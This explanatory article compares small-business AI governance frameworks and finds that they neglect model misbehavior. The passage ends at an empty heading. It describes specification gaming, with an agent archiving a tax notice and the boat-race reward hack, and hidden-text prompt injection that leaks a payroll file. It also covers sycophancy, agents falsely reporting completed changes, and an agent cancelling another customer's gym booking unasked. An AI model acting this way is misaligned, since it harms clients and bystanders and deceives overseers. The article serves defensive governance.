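# What small-business AI governance frameworks leave out about model misbehavior

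## What is a small-business AI governance framework, and what counts as model misbehavior?

A small-business AI governance framework is a policy template, checklist or guide for governing a small organization's use of artificial intelligence (AI). The usual reader is an owner or office manager at a firm with no compliance officer or in-house lawyer, and often no IT department. These documents multiplied after 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT reached ordinary offices and employers had to decide what staff could type into them.

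The obvious worry at that point was data leakage, meaning confidential or personal information reaching people or systems that should not have it. The usual remedy was access control, which sets rules on who or what may use a tool, an account or a set of data. It is less clear whether focusing on leakage and access is still enough now that some AI systems send emails and change files themselves.

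The most familiar format is the acceptable-use policy, which says which AI tools staff may use, for what work, and what information they must not enter. A tool register is a list, often a spreadsheet, of every AI system in the business, with its purpose and the person responsible for it. A checklist lists questions for the owner to answer before the firm buys or turns on a new AI tool. Many frameworks combine these. *Letting AI act for you?* (Dynamic Business, 2026) describes one from Australia's National AI Centre, a public agency, which recommends that beginners name a senior leader as overall owner of AI governance, write a short AI policy and keep a register. The register should include AI built into other products, such as human resources software. A firm can acquire such a system through a routine software update without anyone deciding to buy it.

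### Who writes them, and from what

Besides public agencies, private firms and trade bodies also write these frameworks. Managed IT providers, which run other companies' computers for a monthly fee, give templates to their clients. Software vendors publish guides alongside their products. Consultancies and law firms offer free policies that also promote their paid work, and trade bodies adapt similar material for dentists, builders or accountants. Most of these groups sell something, and a company that manages passwords and devices will naturally focus on them. It is therefore worth checking who wrote a framework, although a commercial motive does not make the advice wrong.

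Few authors start from a blank page. They draw on source standards, the full-length standards, laws and official guidance on AI:

- The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks.
- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for running an AI management system, against which auditors can certify an organization.
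- The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding law, with duties that depend on how risky a use of AI is.
- *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint security guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom; as Dynamic Business noted, its intended readers are government, critical infrastructure and industry rather than small firms in particular.

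To turn any of these into two pages for a plumbing company, someone has to rewrite a long text for a different audience and choose what to keep.

Small firms need the short version because the long ones assume a different kind of organization. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to harmonize the many existing sets of AI guidance, and judged that its comprehensive result was probably still burdensome for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). A large company can spread risk management, compliance and ethics across several departments. In a small one, CSET observed, these duties are likely to fall to a leader who already has another job, and outside help has to fill the gaps.

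Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, reached a similar view from the academic literature on "maturity models", the schemes by which organizations grade their own handling of AI. Those schemes mostly assume formal governance, specialist staff and steady investment. Small firms tend to decide informally, under the strong influence of an owner-manager, and depend on vendors, consultants, cloud platforms and public support. The paper is conceptual and offers no new survey data, but practitioners make the same complaint. Catenacci and Cooke, in *Right-sizing AI governance*, traced the whole discussion of AI governance back to enterprises able to hire and train specialists. (They run a consultancy themselves.)

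The limited survey evidence suggests that small firms do little of this work unaided. *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that a third or fewer of the SMEs using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or researching the legal issues. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a later OECD survey on how firms fill gaps in their digital skills. Some 32% search the internet, 29% hire consultants, 24% ask people they know and 21% use generative AI.

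Small businesses are also short of money. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 73% of the 2,474 owners Goldman Sachs surveyed spend $100 or less a month on AI. All of them had taken part in the bank's small-business training program. A firm with that budget for AI tools is unlikely to commission a governance program, but it can afford a free template.

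### How many small firms use AI, and how many use agents

Estimates of AI use among small firms range from about a fifth to well over four-fifths, depending on who runs the survey and which firms they ask. In Australia, the research company Fifth Quadrant conducts a monthly survey, the SME AI Pulse, for the National AI Centre. Each wave covers at least 400 owners and decision-makers, and the results are weighted to match the national mix of businesses. Leaver (2026) reports in *AI adoption insights* that adoption was 43% between December 2025 and February 2026, down from 45% in the previous quarter.

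Official American figures are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of all businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison averaged six successive rounds of the same survey up to October 2026 and got 22.1% for firms with 10 to 19 employees and 40.7% for those with 250 or more. But *Empowering Small Business* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the figure for small businesses at 66%, and the Goldman Sachs survey put it at 86%.

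Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology, compared with about 35% of those with ten or more and 49% of those with at least 250. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, put the EU figure at 20% for 2025, according to *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* in The Brussels Times, but it counts only businesses with ten or more employees.

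Much of the spread comes from differences in the samples and the questions. Graduates of a Goldman Sachs program are hardly typical owners. The OECD's 61% comes from just over 2,000 SMEs in twelve countries, which the OECD reached through digital platforms they already use, as Bianchini and colleagues made clear. The Census Bureau asks only about use in the previous two weeks. ONS noted that surveys of senior executives, who report on any AI anywhere in the company, give higher numbers than surveys that count use by workers or particular business functions. For a firm of about a dozen people, the official and weighted surveys support a range from a little over a fifth to a little over two-fifths. The higher American numbers are better read as describing keen adopters.

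Even the careful surveys can miss what staff do on their own. ONS found that 55% of British employees reported using AI for work or education. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some of that gap is shadow AI, the use of tools the employer has not approved.

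An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, often without a person approving each step, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves the user to act on it. Leaver described agents as "largely untapped" among Australian SMEs. For *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees and found that 16% used AI. Of those users, 7% used agents, or roughly one business in ninety overall. But the department's phone interviews took place between February and May 2025, a long time ago for this technology.

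A more recent survey from Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud software, gives a much higher figure. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 46% of the "AI-engaged" small and medium-sized businesses surveyed were building or testing agents. That group excludes firms with no interest in AI, and a firm testing an agent doesn't yet rely on it. So probably still only a minority of small firms use agents, though nobody appears to have a representative count for late 2026.

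### An invented accounting firm

The risks are easier to compare in a single setting, such as a hypothetical twelve-person accounting firm with two partners, eight accountants and bookkeepers, an office manager and a receptionist. An outside IT provider maintains the firm's computers and supplied its two-page AI policy, which the office manager updates between other duties.

The firm uses two AI systems. One is a chatbot subscription that staff use to draft letters, summarize tax guidance and check their reasoning. The other, an agent connected to the shared mailbox, reads incoming mail, answers routine questions without waiting for approval, archives finished conversations and opens client folders to attach documents that clients request. On the figures above, the chatbot puts the firm in a sizable minority of businesses its size, and the agent puts it well ahead of most.

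### Three ways for things to go wrong

Staff can misuse the tool. For example, a bookkeeper who is behind with the payroll might paste a client's salary file into a free chatbot through a personal account. The chatbot adds up the columns correctly, but a company that has no contract with the firm now holds the salaries of forty people. This is data leakage through shadow AI, and it is fairly common. CSET cited a 2024 report from Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 80% of AI users at small and medium-sized firms brought their own tools to work. A clear policy, training and an approved alternative all address the problem directly.

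Outsiders can attack through the tool. A criminal could buy a partner's stolen password, log in to the firm's chatbot account and download a year of saved conversations. Again, the AI system itself would have done nothing unusual, and the remedies are familiar access controls, such as requiring a second login step and closing old accounts promptly.

The model itself, the trained program at the core of a chatbot or agent, can also behave badly. The office manager tells the mailbox agent to leave no messages waiting at the end of the day. One busy Friday it archives eleven difficult emails without answering them, including a tax authority's notice with a deadline. The agent has followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose, a failure researchers call specification gaming. It had permission to archive mail, no data left the firm, and nobody broke in or pasted anything into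 the wrong window.

That last case is model misbehavior, which is harmful or unwanted conduct by the AI system itself, whether unprompted or induced by an attacker. It does not include careless use by staff, and the term implies nothing about intentions or consciousness. It also covers quieter failures such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a partner who presses the chatbot to accept a doubtful deduction may get agreement where a colleague would have objected.

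Plain errors, such as a tax rule the chatbot made up, also count as misbehavior, and small firms already worry about them. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 report on employer firms* (2026), 46% of small employers that use AI named accuracy as a challenge, more than named any other. The British businesses in DSIT's research most often named data security and accuracy as difficulties in deploying AI safely.

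The usual safeguard against error is human review, which requires a person to check AI output or approve an AI action before it takes effect. According to Leaver, about half of Australian SMEs that use AI check its outputs before they affect customers. Human review suits the chatbot because someone has to handle its draft letters anyway. The mailbox agent sends its own replies, so no one reviews them first unless the firm adds that step.

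Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, does not fit neatly into this scheme. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads while doing a task. Suppose a stranger sends the accounting firm an ordinary-looking inquiry with an extra line, in white on a white background, telling the assistant to reply with the latest payroll file for a named client. The assistant reads the whole message, opens the client's folder and sends the file.

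This is an attack because it involves a hostile outsider. It is also model misbehavior because the agent treated a sentence in a stranger's email as an order, which a competent receptionist would not have done. The attacker needed no password and exploited no flaw in the mail software, and each step used access that the firm had granted on purpose. Giving the agent only the access its task requires, known as the principle of least privilege, would have limited the damage. But an agent that sends documents to clients must be able to open some documents and send some mail.

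How the firm classifies the incident affects what it does next. If the office manager treats it only as a security breach, the IT provider will look for a stolen password or a malicious attachment and find neither. Treating it only as a product fault sends a complaint to the vendor but leaves the agent able to open every client folder.

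## What do these frameworks say the risks are?

Critics usually say that small-business frameworks treat AI risk almost entirely as data leakage and access control, and leave out ways the model itself can go wrong. Fourteen frameworks from 2025 and 2026 can be used to test this criticism. Nine address small or medium-sized businesses by name, and the other five address businesses in general. Four come from IT providers, four from software vendors, four from consultancies or accounting firms, one from a cybersecurity nonprofit and one from a legal-information blog.

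These documents are a convenience sample from web searches, because there is no obvious register of such frameworks to sample at random. Searching this way makes it easy to find guides that companies publish to attract customers, but it misses the templates that IT providers give privately to their clients.

Many of the facts in these frameworks are also second-hand, so the frameworks are evidence only of what firms are told. Sista AI, which builds and runs AI agents for other companies, and *AI Governance Framework for Small Businesses*, from the analytics vendor Electe, both blame unclear roles for 60 to 70% of governance failures in small companies. Sista AI calls the figure a practitioner estimate, and Electe credits another company's guide.

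### How the scoring works

The scores adapt a rubric from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogs AI risks and the documents meant to govern them. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the rubric to compare 684 US federal documents. A document gets a coverage score of 1 for a risk it does not mention and a 2 for a mention of no more than a few sentences with no specific measure. A 3 requires clearly described measures, typically at least a paragraph of them.

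The rubric counts a risk as mentioned only if the document addresses the risk itself. A law that sets up committees and reporting lines, for example, covers the risk of governance failure only if it explains how those committees might become ineffective. This rule matters a great deal for small-business frameworks because nearly all of them contain general controls, such as a named owner and a quarterly review, that could in principle catch almost any problem.

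A two-page policy can't be expected to spend a paragraph on every risk, so in the adapted version a score of 3 requires only one concrete measure that a firm could carry out. For example, a framework that never mentions prompt injection scores 1, one that warns that attackers can manipulate AI tools scores 2, and one that also tells firms to keep agents away from untrusted web pages scores 3.

The seven topics are data leakage, access control, accuracy, bias and law, prompt injection, unrequested agent actions, and sycophancy. Some of them needed a rule of their own:

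- Access control is a remedy rather than a risk, so any concrete rule on who or what may use a tool, an account or a set of data earns a 3. That includes a list of approved tools or a procedure for approving new ones.
- Bias and law share a score because the frameworks usually raise bias as a source of legal liability. A measure on either is enough.
- On unrequested actions, a framework gets a 2 if it worries about automated systems making harmful decisions, or about keeping agents under control, but never considers that a system might do something outside its instructions.

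One reader assigned the scores, and no second coder checked them. The reader gave doubtful cases the higher score, which favors the frameworks. The MIT project was more careful, comparing several AI models with expert reviewers on six documents before using one model to classify the rest. The scores also don't measure results. Hung and colleagues warned about their own numbers that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance.

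### One template, section by section

TC Computer Consulting's *Free AI Policy Template for Small Businesses* is a good example because it is short and its public page lists every section. The company, an IT provider focused on cybersecurity, kept the policy to ten sections on two pages so that people would read it.

Four of the ten sections deal with tools, accounts and data. The firm keeps a named list of approved tools, with the type of account and the data allowed in each. A never-paste list covers client identifiers, regulated data, passwords and anything under a confidentiality agreement. Staff should treat a prompt like a public post unless the vendor promises otherwise in its contract. They use work accounts with two-step login, and the firm closes those accounts when someone leaves, as it would with email. A named person decides on requests for new tools within a stated time. An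 office manager could put all of this in place within a week, so the template scores 3 on both data leakage and access control.

Accuracy is the hardest risk to score. The human review section in effect assigns drafting to the AI, decisions to people, and responsibility for the content to whoever sends it. The public page does not mention that a draft may be false or tell the reviewer what to check. Accuracy gets a 2. A stricter reader would give it a 1 because a general review rule does not address the risk itself, and a more generous reader would give it a 3 because reading a draft before sending it is the standard remedy for errors.

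The page also gets a 2 for bias and law. Its never-paste list reflects the legal duties that come with some data, and in a disclosure section the firm chooses between two positions on telling clients when AI contributed. The page does not mention bias.

The remaining sections cover the policy's purpose and scope, how to report mistakes, and who owns the policy. The section on mistakes is sensible. It requires staff to report mistakes the same day, protects them from punishment for being honest, and treats hiding a mistake as the violation. One owner reviews the policy every quarter. These rules would help after almost any kind of failure, but they don't address any specific kind, so the template scores 1 on prompt injection, unrequested agent actions and sycophancy.

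If the invented accounting firm had adopted this policy, the bookkeeper who pasted a payroll file into a free chatbot through a personal account would have broken the rules on tools, data and accounts. The policy would list the mailbox agent as an approved tool, along with the data it may handle. But no section covers what the agent may do with the mail, and the review rule is written for cases where a person presses "send".

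The full template is behind a form that asks for a work email address. According to the public page, the download adds a fill-in-the-blank version, the complete never-paste list and a page for staff to sign. The download could still mention agents, so the scores cover only what the company publishes openly. Sign-up forms are common in this market. Mirazon's *Checklist* and the template offered in CMIT Solutions' *What is an AI Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)*, both from IT providers, also require a download, and neither is among the fourteen.

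### The counts

The table shows how many of the fourteen frameworks got each score.

| Topic | Absent (1) | Named, no specific measure (2) | Named, with a measure (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Access control | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Bias and law | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Prompt injection | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrequested agent actions | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 14 | 0 | 0 |

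Most of the frameworks cover at least one kind of model misbehavior, since ten give a measure on accuracy. Every framework mentions data leakage, eleven give a measure against it, and eleven also give one on bias or law. But only two give a measure against prompt injection, only two give one against agent actions that nobody requested, and none mentions sycophancy. Another reader would probably change a few scores, but not enough to close the gap between ten and two.

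The table may contain fewer independent opinions than documents. For example, Yeo & Yeo's *Writing an AI Governance Policy for Your Business* sets out seven steps in nearly the same words as a guide from KPM, another accounting firm. Neither guide is in the table, but if documents in the table shared ideas in this way, the overlap would be hard to spot when the wording differed.

Counts also show only whether a framework mentions a topic, and a framework can have a page about passwords and one line about accuracy. The criticism that these frameworks leave out model misbehavior is easier to defend as a claim about emphasis.

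### Where the charge fits

Be Structured's *AI Governance Policy for Small Business* comes closest to the pattern. Be Structured, an IT provider in Los Angeles, sorts a firm's information into four tiers, from public to restricted, and requires legal and IT approval before any AI tool touches the restricted tier. Its vendor review covers five points:

- where the vendor stores and processes the data
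- whether the vendor trains its models on customers' inputs, and whether the customer can turn that off
- whether the firm can manage access and settings centrally
- which security and compliance certificates the vendor holds
- what the vendor must do after a breach.

The firm should also be able to trace every use of non-public data to a person, and keep the logs for a year.

Be Structured mentions that an AI tool might produce a discriminatory result, but only to explain who would be liable, and the policy has no rule for checking output. (The company covers rules for employees in a separate guide.) It compares three mainstream office AI platforms and says the "governance risk doesn't come from these platforms" but from staff who use free or personal accounts instead. This is a reasonable view of shadow AI, but as a view of AI risk in general, it assumes that an approved tool with the right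 settings won't misbehave.

Salesforce's *How to Create an Internal AI Use Policy That Empowers Employees* lists data leakage and unauthorized access as the major risks. It also covers regulation and company values, but gives no advice on wrong answers. This omission is a little surprising because Salesforce sells AI agents, and the same page recommends one that schedules meetings and answers questions for a team.

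Some of the shorter material is even narrower. CMIT Solutions describes a policy as answering three questions: which tools the firm has approved, what data is off-limits, and what happens when someone needs a new tool. Unimon's *AI Governance for Small Teams* defends the narrow focus, arguing that the relatively greater risks for small firms are mishandled personal information and leaks through shadow AI.

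The sample's nonprofit guide, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *AI Best Practices for Small Businesses*, has a similar emphasis. Three of the four common risks it lists involve information ending up in the wrong place: staff paste confidential material into public tools, developers upload private code, and unapproved tools collect data unseen. The fourth is "hallucination", when a model presents false information as fact. However, the Alliance calls human oversight perhaps the most important safeguard, so the guide's remedies seem less focused on data leakage than its list of risks.

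### Where it does not

Rules for catching wrong answers are common, and some are quite specific. *The 5 essential elements of AI policy for your organisation*, from the accounting firm BDO Belgium, requires employees to fact-check all AI output before using it in external communication and bars them from relying on AI for final decisions on hiring, legal matters or contracts without human approval. RaftLabs' *AI governance for small and mid-size businesses* assigns a reviewer to each kind of output: a lawyer reads contract language, the finance team checks financial analysis, and a recruiter looks at an application before the firm rejects anyone. Petronella Technology Group's *AI Governance for Business* requires reviewers to know the subject and adds quarterly accuracy and bias audits for tools that produce customer-facing content or inform business decisions.

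A few of these frameworks warn that human review can itself fail. KPMG's *The C-suite's guide to building trust in AI* (2025) describes an organization that measured its AI system's accuracy by how often human checkers corrected it. When corrections fell, nobody could tell whether the system had improved or the checkers had become complacent. Sista AI calls an approval step that comes up forty times a day "theater", and advises owners to save approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo. Google Workspace's *Best Practices for Deploying AI at Scale* (2025) lists having no person to validate output as a common pitfall, and says the danger of blind trust grows with the number of people using a tool. Small firms also have fewer people to notice an error, so they may have more to worry about than this suggests.

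Two frameworks focus mainly on bias and legal liability. *AI Legal Risk* (2026), written for the site Legal Basics by an author signing as chris, opens with liability for what AI tools produce. A firm is responsible if its hiring software filters out applicants unlawfully, or if its chatbot misstates the returns policy. The checklist sorts tools by exposure and forbids running the riskiest, those that make decisions about money, people or legal duties, fully unsupervised.

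Jones IT's *The SME Guide to AI Risk Management That Actually Works* rejects the view that AI risk is just security risk, a view one would expect an IT provider to hold. It tells owners that their existing cybersecurity practices do not cover AI systems, because those systems inherit bias, change over time and make mistakes that nobody can predict individually. The guide mentions data exposure only in passing, has almost no access rules, and is the only framework that scores 1 on access control.

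Electe's guide includes a case close to specification gaming. A retailer uses AI to reorder stock and distribute it among its shops. The system does well on average but underestimates demand in some areas, so a few shops keep running out while others build up surplus. The team misses the problem because it watches only the overall figures. Electe recommends that someone monitor results separately, that a manager compare them with what is happening in the shops, and that the firm test for regional differences. The case gets a 2 on unrequested actions because the guide presents the problem as a forecasting fault in a system that does the job it was given. The advice would still suit a firm whose mailbox agent had a perfect record of emptying the inbox.

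Several documents outside the count take a similarly broad view. Paychex's *How To Create an AI Policy*, from a payroll company, names improper data sharing as one of four risks, alongside compliance violations, biased output and false information. Wipfli's *AI governance checklist* (2026), from an accounting and advisory firm, has seven pillars, of which privacy and security are two. Microsoft offers business leaders six principles, including fairness, reliability and transparency. Such principles could cover any failure, but a principle of reliability gives an owner no instructions for dealing with a particular chatbot. An Intuit help page instead describes what the company's own AI does. It assures users of the bookkeeping program QuickBooks that generative AI does not calculate their numbers and that they remain in control.

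### Agents and prompt injection

RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, covers agents most thoroughly in *Practical agentic AI security guardrails for small and medium sized businesses*. It tells small businesses to run powerful agents on a separate machine that holds no live data, and to give each agent its own account with access only to the files and programs its task requires. The business should also list the systems an agent may use and block the rest.

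Beyond access control, RSM recommends that someone spot-check the agent's logs for unusual behavior, such as large exports or activity at strange hours. It also recommends a short plan that names the person who will shut the system down and cancel its credentials. It advises businesses to train staff not to have an agent summarize links from sources they do not trust, and to check the agent's settings and stored memory from time to time for unfamiliar web addresses or odd instructions.

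That last advice is about prompt injection, although RSM never uses the term or describes an attack from start to finish. An owner who follows the guide will be better protected but won't fully understand the threat. The guide covers what an agent can access and who might take control of it, but not wrong answers, such as an agent sending a client the wrong tax deadline.

Sista AI covers similar ground in much less space. Its checklist has an agent pause for approval before issuing an expensive refund or granting someone access. It also gives owners questions to ask agent vendors, including what damage could result if the agent "is tricked". The company tells readers to expect a list of everything the agent can reach, rather than a promise that it will never happen. That question alone earns Sista AI a 3 for prompt injection, which is generous. It is weak on the most familiar risk, employees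 pasting customer information into public chatbots. It notes that a sales representative may be doing this with customer emails and has the owner record it in the tool inventory, but sets no rule against it.

Jones IT's framework is the third to mention the attack. It warns that attackers can exploit AI systems through "carefully crafted inputs" and says that reliability under attack is the most important thing to measure in systems that hostile users can reach. It scores 2 because a small firm would not know how to measure that, and the guide does not explain how.

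Newer material outside the count is more direct. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Agent Security Risks for Small Businesses*, names manipulation through malicious inputs, excessive permissions, and uncontrolled movement of data as the three main concerns. But the headline is about "data access risks", and Corbeels describes permissions as the core problem. RSM and Sista AI place the emphasis in much the same way. When the three discuss prompt injection, they mostly treat it as another reason to limit access. That advice is sound, but it gives the reader little idea that the agent may misuse the access it is supposed to have.

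Omago, a small vendor, comes closest to describing unrequested action. It points out that nothing stops an agent from doing something its settings permit but its owner never intended, and says the written policy should set that limit. LG Networks, an IT provider, goes further and has firms prohibit sending AI-generated content automatically. Under that rule, the accounting firm's mailbox agent could not answer anyone without a person's approval.

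*5 Steps to Implementing AI Agents for Small Businesses*, an e-book from Salesforce, which sells AI agents, advises firms to define an agent's tasks exactly, restrict its access to sensitive records and decide when it must hand over to a person. It also recommends regular monitoring and a procedure for situations that the agent cannot handle. This advice is useful, but the e-book's example of a guardrail is that the agent should always sound professional and helpful, which would not stop it from archiving a tax authority's notice.

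### Sycophancy

None of the fourteen frameworks mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want to hear. The closest advice is KPMG's call for "healthy scepticism" toward answers that seem convincing and Google Workspace's warning about blind trust. Both concern false information, which a careful reader can check against a source.

These frameworks most often recommend human review as the remedy for bad output, but it may not help when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In a small firm, the person who asks the chatbot for an opinion is often the person who reviews the answer. If a partner wants a deduction to be allowable and the chatbot wrongly says it is, the partner will see nothing in the reply that looks like an error.

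### How the frameworks compare

The table breaks the totals down by document. It omits sycophancy because all fourteen documents score 1 on it. The first nine documents address small or medium-sized businesses by name.

| Framework | Data leakage | Access control | Accuracy | Bias and law | Prompt injection | Unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC Computer Consulting | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
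| RSM | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sista AI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Be Structured | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RaftLabs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Jones IT | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| chris | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Electe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| BDO | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Salesforce | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Petronella Technology Group | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
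| Google Workspace | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| KPMG | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

No framework gives a measure for all six of these topics. Sista AI lacks only a rule on what staff may paste. RSM is strong on agents but has nothing on accuracy. A small firm that wanted all six would have to know that its framework was incomplete and combine it with at least one other.

The gap isn't limited to advice for small firms. The three frameworks that mention prompt injection are all for small or medium-sized businesses. None of the five general frameworks mentions it, although four of them come from large companies. The frameworks' age may partly explain the gap. The BDO, Google and KPMG documents date from 2025, and KPMG wrote in its guide that very few organizations had yet deployed agents across the business. By 2026, *Board oversight of Agentic AI*, written for company directors by KPMG's American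 firm, was describing systems that start transactions and make decisions within set limits, sometimes while managers monitor the results instead of approving each step. But age can't explain everything, because TC Computer Consulting and Be Structured published their frameworks in 2026 and left agents out.

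## What happens when an agent does something nobody asked for?

Few of the fourteen frameworks prepare a firm for unrequested agent actions, which can arise from the ordinary way an agent works.

### How an agent turns an instruction into actions

An agent is a language model inside an ordinary program. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, describe the division of labor: the model chooses the actions, and the surrounding software carries them out in the company's systems. For the accounting firm's mailbox agent, the process goes roughly like this:

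1. The program gives the model the office manager's instruction, some standing instructions from the vendor and a list of available actions, such as reading, replying, archiving and opening a client folder.
2. The model writes a request for one action, perhaps opening the oldest unread message.
3. The program performs the action and returns the result to the model as text.
4. The model reads the result and requests another action, and the cycle repeats.
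5. When the model writes that the task is finished, the program stops and shows the office manager a short report, which the model also wrote.

A one-sentence instruction can lead to dozens of actions. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models simulated office work. The median run used tools 22 times, or 41 times when the agent was also told to keep going until the task was done. The model has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out, including which methods are acceptable. As Axios put it in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, people defined the objective "while the agents improvised the means". No step in the cycle compares an action with what the office manager would have wanted.

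### Where the result departs from the request

Some instructions are ambiguous. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move them to the trash, where the user can recover them for 30 days, or delete them permanently. Either action fits the wording of the request, but a sensible new employee would use the trash or ask first.

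Specification gaming can happen even when the wording is clear. An instruction usually describes a visible sign of what the person wants, and an agent may be able to produce that sign without achieving what the person wants. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. The mailbox agent took the same kind of shortcut to an empty inbox. Agents are especially likely to take such shortcuts when the intended route is slow or blocked.

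Over-optimization means pursuing a reasonable goal too far. Suppose the accounting firm tells its agent to keep reply times short. At first service improves, because clients no longer wait two days for a simple answer. Eventually the agent can get faster only by replying without opening the client's file, so the answers get worse while the average reply time keeps falling.

The agent can also report its own work falsely. Its closing report is text generated by the model, not a log of what happened, so it can be wrong. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a user asks the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The system refuses the correction, so an agent that sends the message anyway misinforms the clinic about the allergy record. An owner who reads only the agent's reports would not learn of this, or of the eleven emails in the archive.

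### The gym waitlist

The best-known case of an unrequested action began in April 2026, when Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, asked an AI agent to book popular classes at his gym in Melbourne. The agent, a program called OpenClaw connected to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. The story became widely known only on August 10, when ABC News in Australia reported it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the incident to April 30.

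The agent made the booking and told Bird it had found a way to reserve places well before the gym normally allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the first person on the waitlist, that this had worked, and that Bird was now third. Bird asked it to put the other customer back, but it could not. According to Men's Fitness, that customer would have had to rejoin at the end of the waitlist.

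The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* recounts that the agent apologized and said it should have done a dry run, a rehearsal with no real effect. Bird then had it draft a warning to the company that makes the booking software, and he approved the message before it went out. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," Bird wrote at the time in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*.

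The account is plausible, but nearly all of it comes from Bird and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported considerable public skepticism for that reason. He has since deleted his post without explanation and declined an interview with the BBC, whose report appears in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. ABC News did not name the gym or the software company, which would not discuss specific security matters.

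Security specialists still took it seriously. Bruce Schneier had long used this sort of example as a hypothetical in talks about AI "genies", systems that grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended. "It's happened," Schneier (2026) wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild*.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, responded the day after the ABC report with a statement addressed to small businesses, among others. ASD (2026) treated the case as an example of goal misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that differs from what its user wants. It also warned of specification gaming by name, and said that over-optimization, ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make unsafe actions more likely. It referred readers to the joint guidance on agents that it helped write.

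This reading fits, although the trouble started with an ambiguity. Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent acted as if he had told it to go ahead. Other agents do this too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a simulated user ask three coding models only "how" and "why" questions, then checked whether the models changed anything. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model.

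### Would a data-and-access policy have caught it?

Suppose the accounting firm follows the two-page policy from TC Computer Consulting, and its office manager uses a similar agent to get a colleague into an oversubscribed tax course. The agent is an approved tool, uses the firm's own account with the course provider, and receives no client information. If it removes a stranger from the waitlist, the firm has still followed every rule about tools, data and accounts.

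It is a little harder to say whether Bird's agent stayed within the access he had given it. Bird wrote that he gave it permission to act on his behalf inside the booking system. Men's Fitness, drawing on the ABC investigation, said the problem was not a stolen password. The agent was very likely using Bird's ordinary membership. But Bird himself had no right to cancel another member's place, and the booking software should have refused the request but did not.

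So access control did fail, but at the software company, where Bird could neither see the weakness nor fix it. He had decided which system the agent could enter but had set no limit on what it could do to other people once it was there. A policy about tools and logins would not have prompted him to set one.

For the gym, the case looks more like a conventional security problem. A customer's software altered the gym's waitlist, so a policy on how the gym's own staff use AI would not have helped. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, advises small businesses to ask their booking providers what checks separate one customer's account from another's. Such access controls would probably have prevented the harm.

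The gym case is therefore weaker evidence against data-and-access policies than it first appears. Sadon and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In most of their tasks, a gateway between the agent and the company's systems blocked every change and returned a message saying that no change had been made. The access controls worked, but agents still told customers and colleagues that the changes had gone through.

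### Damage to a firm's own records

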